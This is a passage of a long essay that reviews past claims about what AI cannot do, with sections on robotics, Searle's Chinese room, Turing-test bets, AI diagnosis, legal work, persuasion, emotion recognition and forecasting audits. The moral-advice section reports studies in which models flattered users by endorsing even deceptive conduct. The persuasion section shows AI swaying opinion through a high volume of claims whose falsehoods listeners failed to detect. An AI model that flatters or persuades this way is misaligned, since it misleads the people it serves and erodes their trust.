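By 2007 the dispute with Minsky was over, and Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, discussed researchers who had tried to take his advice. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that kept no internal model of the world and reacted directly to their sensors. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at one another. It reacted to objects according to their role in the game, so any block close enough was something to kick. Dreyfus thought both approaches had avoided the frame problem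 without solving it, because the designers had fixed in advance what could matter and neither system could learn that something new had become important.

Dreyfus argued that people can tell what is relevant because experience changes how the world looks to them. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but notices the writing on the board, and if the room gets too warm, feels drawn to open a window without consulting a list of facts about windows. Dreyfus thought that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found the mechanism in rabbits. In Freeman's model, the response of a rabbit's brain to a smell depends on what earlier smells have meant for the animal, and the whole pattern of responses changes each time the rabbit learns something new.

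He concluded from this that, because things matter to people through their needs, their size and the way they move, a program that found the same things significant would have to include a simulated body "very much like ours", with human needs, pleasures and pains. He wrote that computers containing detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". That comes close to "not ever", although he had hedged on the underlying theory, saying that time would tell whether Freeman's model was right.

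### Relevance without a body

The criticism of hand-written frames still stands, since nobody has made them work outside narrow subjects. The claim about bodies has held up less well. Language models have no hunger or hands, yet the ten models tested on unstated conditions took account of most of those conditions, and the best did about as well as the human raters.

Dreyfus's own example was a bet on a horse race. A person usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but would see at once that an allergy to goldenrod matters if the track is full of it. Dreyfus had once found this ability nearly magical, since anything can be relevant to anything. A model can learn some of it from text, as it learns facts about wardrobes and doors, because people write about what matters to them, and it doesn't have to share their needs to do so.

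Having a body is not sufficient either. Brooks's robots had bodies, but Dreyfus reported that Cog, a humanoid robot Brooks built later, reached none of its goals and ended up in a museum. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) concludes more generally that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's internal states to the things they are about.

Dreyfus might have replied that a sense of relevance learned second-hand will fail in situations nobody has written about. The remaining weakness of language models fits that reply in one respect, because they most often overlook that an object has to be physically present, which people learn by arriving somewhere without it. The strongest model had largely overcome this weakness without a body, so the evidence suggests that lacking a body makes such judgments harder but not impossible.

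His later defenders have shifted the argument. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified, but objects that they reduce relevance to a calculation of closeness between lists of numbers, without caring about anything. That may be true, but it is no longer a claim about what machines can do. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) addresses performance more directly, attributing models' fluent false statements to their having only language and no world to live in. If so, training should never remove the problem entirely. Persistent errors would not prove the explanation, though, because people who do live in the world also misremember with confidence.

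In a footnote to the 2007 paper, Dreyfus added reinforcement learning to Freeman's model to explain how a rabbit learns to approach a carrot. The animal learns what reward to expect and changes its behaviour when the expectation drops. This suggests how his view could have been more accommodating, because DeepMind's Go programs also use reinforcement learning. A Go program doesn't need to win the way an animal needs to eat, but its reward signal does make some events count for more than others. Dreyfus accepted this role for reward in the rabbit's movements, but still insisted that a program would need a humanlike body to share people's sense of what matters.

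### Moravec's paradox and household robots

Physical work is the fairest test of a claim about bodies, and it has long been difficult for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to give a computer an adult's ability at checkers or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. People don't notice how difficult perceiving and moving are because they do both without effort. Moravec still expected robots to match people before the middle of this century.

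Perception no longer fits the paradox well. Programs recognise everyday objects, and Waymo's cars deal with city traffic without having any needs. Handling objects is still hard for machines. In 2004 Levy and Murnane named crossing a crowded room to pick an apple out of a bowl as an unsolved problem for machines. Twenty years later Peiqi Liu and colleagues tried something very similar in ten real homes with OK-Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. After someone scanned the room with a phone, the robot had to find a named object, pick it up and drop it in a named place. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and 82% in rooms without clutter.

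Robots do better with narrower skills. Also in 2024, Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained a separate program for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a napkin. These programs succeeded 90% of the time on average in places and with objects new to the robot. Another AI model checked the result of each attempt and had the robot try again if it had failed.

A success rate of 90% per action is not enough for housework. If a chore takes ten such actions and any failure spoils it, the robot finishes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its chores. To finish 90%, it needs a success rate of about 99% per action. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested 50 whole chores in simulated homes. The organisers supplied 10,000 recordings of people performing the chores by remote control. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly completed chores.

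In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence used a model called π0.5 to control robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in real homes they had never been in. The model made frequent mistakes, but its performance in new homes improved as the number of homes in its training data grew. With about a hundred homes, it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself.

For tidying, Physical Intelligence's result favours the explanation that robots are clumsy because they lack data, not because nothing matters to them. More recordings should help a great deal if the problem is a lack of data, but not much if it is that nothing matters to robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, whereas the demonstrations for the BEHAVIOR Challenge come to about 1,200 hours.

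Robots have probably improved since these tests. Success rates in unfamiliar places are better evidence of that than demonstration videos, because the robots' owners choose which videos to publish. In the RoboQuest tests of October 2026, leading models had more trouble searching than moving. So part of what remains of Moravec's paradox is the difficulty of deciding where to look, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by sensing what a situation calls for. His claim that this takes a humanlike body has not been disproved for physical work, but robots without one keep getting better at such work.

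### Searle's room

Searle published his argument in 1980 and was still applying it in 2011, when IBM's program Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson had not understood the questions, or even that it had won.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, but he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He reasoned that programs consist of rules about the form of symbols, minds have thoughts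 that mean something, and form alone does not produce meaning.

Searle denied only that running a program could be enough for understanding. He thought the brain was itself a machine, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers would understand too. But his claim covers every method in this history. It applies to neural networks as well as Symbolic AI, because the man in the room could also do a network's multiplications by hand.

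The verdict on Searle's Chinese room argument is "not testable by performance", as it would have been in 1980, because the argument grants perfect performance from the start. Searle would say that a model that answers every question about Chinese poetry is only following rules, like the person in the room. Looking inside the model does not help either, since he would call whatever researchers found there more symbol manipulation.

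But the argument makes no prediction about what a program will fail to do, so nobody can use it to decide whether a machine will read a cheque, pass an exam or take over a job. Searle also never specified which causal powers of the brain produce understanding, so an engineer who wanted to reproduce them would not know what to build. People ordinarily judge whether others understand by what they say and do. Searle replied that nobody seriously doubts that other people have minds, which is true, but it doesn't explain how to settle a case where there is real doubt.

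The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply think this begs the question. They argue that if one brain could run such a program, it might contain a second mind that understands Chinese, and the man's ignorance would be no evidence against it.

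The intuition may also be unreliable because the task is so large. A language model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion multiplications to produce one piece of a word. A man who did one every second without sleeping would need about 2,200 years. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990 with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for him to see them. Searle could reply that physics has since explained how light works, while nobody has explained how form would become meaning.

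*The Vector Grounding Problem* tries to supply part of that explanation. It argues that an internal state can be about something in the world if the system's training selected that state for getting the thing right. Some language models may meet this condition, it argues, for instance when developers reward them for accurate answers. On this view, a symbol's meaning depends on its history and use, so the man in the room can't find it by examining only the symbol's shape. Searle's supporters would say that this explains how the outputs become useful but leaves out understanding.

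The argument still has adherents. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes a division between people who conclude from language models' success at conversation that the models think and people who accept the success but reject the conclusion, as the Chinese Room argument does. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues from biology that living things make and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, while a program's goals come from outside. Its subtitle makes a "not ever" claim, that artificial agents are not "and won't be" proper agents, but its argument is about the current approach to AI.

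Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment does make a prediction. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then cuts in and impersonates one of the people. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks, the octopus has no idea, because it has never connected words with things. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model of the time, and got nonsense. Later language models give sensible advice about the bear, though the paper may have been in their training data.

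## Judgement, persuasion and taste

Much professional work is hard to check quickly. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and two good lawyers can read one contract differently. In their 2003 table of workplace tasks, Autor and colleagues placed several tasks of this kind among those whose rules nobody could state: medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading or selling, and managing others.

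### What the 2003 table predicted

The table gives an expected "computer impact" for each group of tasks. For record-keeping and calculation, it is "substantial substitution". For diagnosis, law, persuasion and management, it is "strong complementarities", meaning that computers would make the people who do the work more productive. One of the economists' examples was a lawyer whose research improves because a computer can search the literature thoroughly. Nothing in the table rules out computers ever doing this work. The economists added that "very few computer-based technologies" could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, which is a "not now" claim.

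So there are two things to check: whether machines can now do these tasks, and whether they help the experts or outdo them.

### Three things "judge" can mean

A program that marks school essays might give the same marks as experienced examiners. Where two examiners disagree, it might give the mark the essay deserves, but judging what the essay deserves requires some standard other than the examiners' opinions. If a school lets the program fail a pupil, people will ask who is entitled to make that decision and who is responsible for mistakes.

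Tests can show whether a machine matches human judgement, but they can show whether it is right only if something besides opinion eventually provides the answer, as a biopsy does for a suspected tumour. Tests can't settle who is entitled to decide, since societies often refuse that power to people who judge well, such as a spectator who has a better view than the referee.

### Diagnosis

In 2025 Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published a comparison of AMIE, a medical chatbot, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text, in random order, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists who assessed the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The format favoured AMIE, because doctors seldom meet new patients by text and the actors had no real illnesses for a doctor to examine.

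Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors each diagnose 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital from what staff had recorded by triage. Other doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing their source. The model was right or very close in 67% of cases, and the two doctors in 55% and 50%. With only 76 patients, some of that gap may be luck. The model also relied on a nurse to see the patient and choose what to record.

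The 2003 remark about novel problems therefore no longer holds for diagnosis from written information. The prediction about complementarity did poorly in a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), who gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial gave the doctors no training in using the model, so practice might change the result.

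Despite these scores, machines are not responsible for patients. Adam Rodman, one of the doctors behind the Boston study, has pointed out that there is no formal framework for holding anyone accountable for an AI diagnosis.

### Legal writing and legal decisions

The 2003 prediction has so far held up better for lawyers. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students do six legal tasks, some with AI and some without. With AI, the students worked much faster and did better work on most of the tasks. Those using o1-preview, one of the two tools, also included more invented material in their work, the sort of error for which courts have fined lawyers.

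An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) illustrates why deciding a case as human judges would can differ from deciding it correctly. They reused a test in which some thirty US federal judges had ruled on an appeal in a war crimes case. The test varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure, which has no legal relevance. The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' rulings, while the precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

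GPT-4o failed to imitate federal judges. Whether it did better or worse than they did depends on whether judges should apply the law and disregard sympathy, or whether mercy is part of justice. Testing more cases would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what a correct ruling is.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure, since a persuader either changes somebody's opinion or doesn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

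The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
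|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader in the first two studies, which included all the debaters, reliably beat the AI. In a further experiment, canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

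The AI's lead came largely from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, and a better one than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

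A machine can persuade people without judging the issue well. The accuracy of its claims depends on the model and on the people who deploy it. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made far more claims per message than those in an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect.

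The effect also faded over the next five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the humans, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers in text, and Hackenburg and his co-authors acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

The 2003 remark about persuasive arguments was true then but no longer is. Complementarity again found little support. The debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

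Of the economists' claims about the tasks on the 2003 list, the one about management has the least evidence against it. *EuroExec* (2026) tested frontier models on the kind of decisions European executives face and found that the models fell short of expert judgement. Managing people also involves more than making decisions on paper, because employees may resent an order, leave, or need somebody to defend them to the board.

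### A bet on the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass this test by 2029.

Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that a computer without human experiences "cannot fool a smart judge" who is set on exposing it, and that no machine would successfully emulate human qualities such as vision and passion before the bet ran out. Computers have no bodies or feelings, he argued, so a judge could expose one by asking about human experience. He also objected to Kurzweil's plan to have machines learn from scanned books, because most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit and so "will not be found in books". Still, he accepted that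 computers might be creative, could imagine one winning *Jeopardy!*, and called it impossible to foresee "when, or even if" one would fool a judge. Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual.

Language models have since passed a version of the test without them. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 people played over a thousand five-minute games. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was taken for the human 23% of the time. In a later round of 15-minute games, GPT-5 reached 59%.

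GPT-4.5 won 36% of games when prompted only to convince the judge that it was human, and 73% when also prompted to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose the machine, but in these games they were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face. Lenat had made much the same mistake about common sense. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, although few did.

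The terms of the bet are much harder. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, even a perfect imitator would pass the ranking test only somewhat more than half the time.

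No published experiment has met these terms, so Kapor's forecast stands for now. The bet stays open until a computer passes or 2029 ends. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Kapor's argument that book learning could not supply a convincing account of human life fails for conversations of up to 15 minutes, but a two-hour interview by a trained judge remains a serious test of it. A pass would not answer Searle's question about understanding.

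### Knowledge that comes from living in a society

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, gave a more exact account than Kapor of what machines would lack. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first goes unsaid only because nobody has bothered to say it. The second belongs to the body, such as how to keep a bicycle upright, and Collins thought a machine could have it. The third belongs to a society, and he considered it out of reach. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for example, takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between countries and keeps changing. People learn this by living among others, and Collins saw no way to build a machine that could do the same.

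Collins also devised a way to measure such knowledge. He had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a 2006 experiment, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists tried to pick out the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins. He concluded that people can become fluent in a group's expertise through long immersion in its talk, without practising it themselves.

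Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a machine with this game. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. They registered this prediction in advance. In earlier games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

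The researchers scored the games by subtracting wrong identifications from right ones and dividing by the total, so that 1 means judges always spotted the human and 0 means they did no better than chance. In 36 games, some longer than an hour, 17 judges chose the person, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. The score was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03.

With so few games, the test could easily miss a real difference. Under the researchers' criterion, the model would have failed only if the judges had been right at least about 24 times out of 36. The model also had some help, because the program told it how long the human's answer was. But the judges' mistakes are informative, because they relied on colloquial Finnish, which has been the best cue for catching an outsider in games between people. They gave it as their reason for calling an answer human in 23 exchanges and were right in two.

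Collins's general claim that a machine cannot acquire a society's unspoken knowledge has not held up. Waymo's cars also cope with the traffic he used as his example. His point about change holds up better. Jones and Bergen had to put recent news and the students' current course list into the prompts, because a model's training stops on a certain date while the group's life goes on. Experience may also matter more in some circles than in others. In a 2025 game Segersven ran with rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

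### Hofstadter and the mazurka

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music and answered "Yes, but not soon". He argued that music is a language of emotions, so a program would first need emotions as complex as a person's.

In the 1990s Hofstadter came across EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that analysed a composer's scores, cut them into fragments and recombined them into new pieces in the same style. He began playing audiences a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. At the Eastman School of Music, a leading American conservatory, most listeners thought EMI's was the real Chopin. He was shaken, and in a 2001 essay he considered whether Chopin, music or the human mind might be shallower than he had believed. He took some comfort in EMI's lack of a style of its own and its dependence on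 the composers it copied.

EMI had no emotions, so the condition Hofstadter set in 1979 was wrong, at least about what moves listeners. Newer music generators have extended the result to ordinary songs. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to sort three tracks correctly into human and machine-made. That is less striking than it sounds, because someone guessing at random would fail seven times out of eight.

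It is harder to say whether the machine or the artist it imitates deserves the credit, and the best evidence comes from prose. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked students from leading creative writing programmes and several AI models to write passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Other trained writers, who didn't know who or what had written each passage, strongly preferred the human ones. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the preference reversed. Experts can thus notice where a general model falls short, and further training can produce writing they prefer. But ChatGPT needed the author's books for this, as EMI needed Chopin's scores. No comparable test exists of whether a model can invent a style that others want to copy.

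Hofstadter's better-known change of mind came in 2023 and was about thought in general. In Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter* he said he had expected it to be "hundreds of years" before anything remotely like a human mind appeared, and that some of his "most core beliefs" were collapsing. He was especially surprised that so much could come from networks in which signals travel in only one direction. He had made similar remarks in private since at least 2014, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, while criticising GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public.

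Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence of what machines can do, though it is good evidence of what he had expected. He also kept some of his doubts. He mentioned a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. In a text reprinted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he warned against treating systems with no experience outside text as "perfectly reliable authorities about the world".

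### Moral advice and machine examiners

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) took 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, and had 900 Americans rate Appiah's advice and GPT-4o's. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

These ratings measure approval, which is an imperfect proxy for good advice because people may approve of an adviser who flatters them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who received the flattering answers rated them as better and became less willing to repair the quarrel they had asked about.

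Some mistakes can be caught even when nobody agrees on the right answer. If an adviser tells someone to do a thing, then tells them not to when they ask the same question in other words, one of those answers must be wrong. Advice that depends on the phrasing can't be the product of sound judgement, though consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) put moral dilemmas to several models in two wordings, so that "yes" to one meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever wording was used, a bias that people did not show.

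The same test works on models that grade other models' answers, which developers now use on a huge scale. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But model judges tended to favour longer answers, and some changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

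How well models judge depends on the task and on whether they were trained for it. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine general models listened to spoken dialogues and tried to tell whether a machine was taking part. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people, and several called almost everything human. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with both human and AI judges. In an early version from 2022, simple trained classifiers were better than the human judges at telling people's answers from machines'.

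### Reading feelings from faces

Hibbard wanted machines to learn what human happiness is from people's faces and voices. Companies later sold software that claimed to read the emotions of job applicants, pupils and drivers. The data is the obstacle to reading emotions this way, and a better learning algorithm would not remove it.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues (2019) reviewed about a thousand studies on whether facial expressions reliably show what people feel. People do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they scowl less than about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Expressions also vary across cultures and situations, and among people in the same situation.

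Suppose one person in ten at a meeting is angry, angry people scowl 30% of the time, and the others scowl 10% of the time. Of 1,000 people, 30 are angry and scowling, and 90 are scowling for some other reason. A program that detects scowls perfectly and reports them as anger will be wrong about three out of four scowlers and will miss 70 of the 100 angry people. More photographs cannot fix these errors, because the missing information is not in the face.

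High scores for emotion-recognition software usually measure how well it predicts the emotion a viewer would see in a face. People labelled the training photographs with the emotion they thought they saw, or actors posed the emotion on request. The software can therefore match viewers almost perfectly and still repeat their mistakes about what the person felt.

Later research has mostly supported the review. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that measured people's faces during strong emotions. The full expected expression appeared about 13% of the time, and at least part of it about 23%. The best evidence against the review comes from Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021), who used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tend to accompany the same kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, in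 most parts of the world. However, this links expressions to occasions rather than feelings, and the network had learned its categories from human labels.

AI can judge emotions better when it has more than a face to go on. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or how best to respond. The models averaged 81% and people 56%. People agree on the answer more easily when the situation is described, but the characters are invented, so the answer key still records what the tests' designers thought.

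Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law's preamble cites doubts about the science, including limited reliability, and the imbalance of power between employer and employee, which a more accurate system would not correct. In other settings the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires anyone using it to tell the people exposed to it. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to an employer who has a language model search the wording of staff emails for signs of anger.

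## How to judge present claims about AI's limits

All the verdicts so far rely on hindsight. Someone who hears in December 2026 that AI will never do a certain task has only the claim, the reason given for it and the reputation of the person making it. Several researchers have checked old predictions to find out how reliable a guide that reputation is.

### Audits of old predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could match people. The experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for other people. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already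 failed showed the same pattern.

Research on other kinds of experts gives reason to doubt predictions of human-level AI. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared two early forecasts. In 1955 four leading scientists, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance within two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted that progress would stall. Dreyfus was closer to the truth, although anyone judging by credentials would have trusted the Dartmouth group.

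Forecasters are also poor judges of their own record. Nine volunteers checked 172 statements about 2009 from Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book. They rated 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific predictions. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

Muehlhauser found that the surviving forecasts are a poor sample of what experts believed. Of the 65 he classified, 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found less optimism than the famous quotations suggest. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed such machines as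 a medium-term prospect, partly because the early optimism had failed publicly, and the sceptics of the 2000s inherited that caution.

In the most recent audit, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found errors in the opposite direction. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

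Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formally validating the proof could take several years.

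Todd blames part of his error on thinking in straight lines. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, someone who expects it to gain five points every six months will predict 25% two years after the start, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 80%. According to Muehlhauser, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1963 that prophecies which extend the past in a straight line are usually "far too conservative".

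Todd's audit is limited because it covers a short period of fast progress and mostly concerns test scores and revenue. He also chose which forecasts to include, many of them his own. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that dates are hard to predict because some goals need a new idea, not just work and money. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof in 2026.

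### Optimists who were wrong

Todd's results don't justify always betting on the machines. Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He reprinted the forecast in a 1965 book, and it failed even with his qualifications. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that a machine able to take over the hardest scientific problems would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

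Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, made the best-known recent mistake of this kind. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists than when he spoke. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

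Programs became good at finding particular diseases in scans. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals kept ordering more scans. Many programs also looked for only one or a few conditions, and some did worse in hospitals they had not been trained on. Hinton had concluded that nobody would need radiologists because machines would read scans, but that conclusion needs separate evidence.

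### Six questions

Experts' forecasts have been both too early and too late, so shifting them all in the same direction would not correct them. Examining the reason for a claim is more useful, and the cases from the 2000s suggest six questions to ask.

1. How strong is the claim as worded? The inventors of the CAPTCHA said only that programs could not pass such tests yet, so a program that passed one did not prove them wrong.
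2. Does the reason concern the task or today's method? Autor, Levy and Murnane's reason for doubting that computers could drive in traffic applied to programs whose rules people had written.
3. Does the claim assume that machines must work as people do? Douglas Hofstadter thought a program would need emotions to write beautiful music, and a program without any fooled an audience at a conservatory.
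4. What result would refute it? Asirra's designers named a figure, 60% of cat and dog photographs, and Philippe Golle could beat it within months.
5. Does it concern typical or worst-case performance? AlexNet recognised most photographs but mistook a slightly altered school bus for an ostrich.
6. Is the missing thing in the data at all? Better software cannot find anger in a photograph of a face if the face does not show it.

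These questions do not produce a score. A sound reason that concerns only today's method can stop applying when the method changes, while a reason based on missing information applies until somebody finds another source for that information.

Some claims seem untestable, but the intuition behind them may still imply a testable prediction. Armstrong and colleagues derived one from the intuition behind Searle's Chinese room. If brains understand and programs do not, and if understanding makes it easier to behave as though one understands, then a machine built from brain-like parts should pass the Turing test before an ordinary program does. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Chatbots running on ordinary chips have since passed five-minute versions of the test, and no machine built from brain-like parts has. Searle never made this prediction, so its failure counts only against the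 intuition.

### LeCun on what text leaves out

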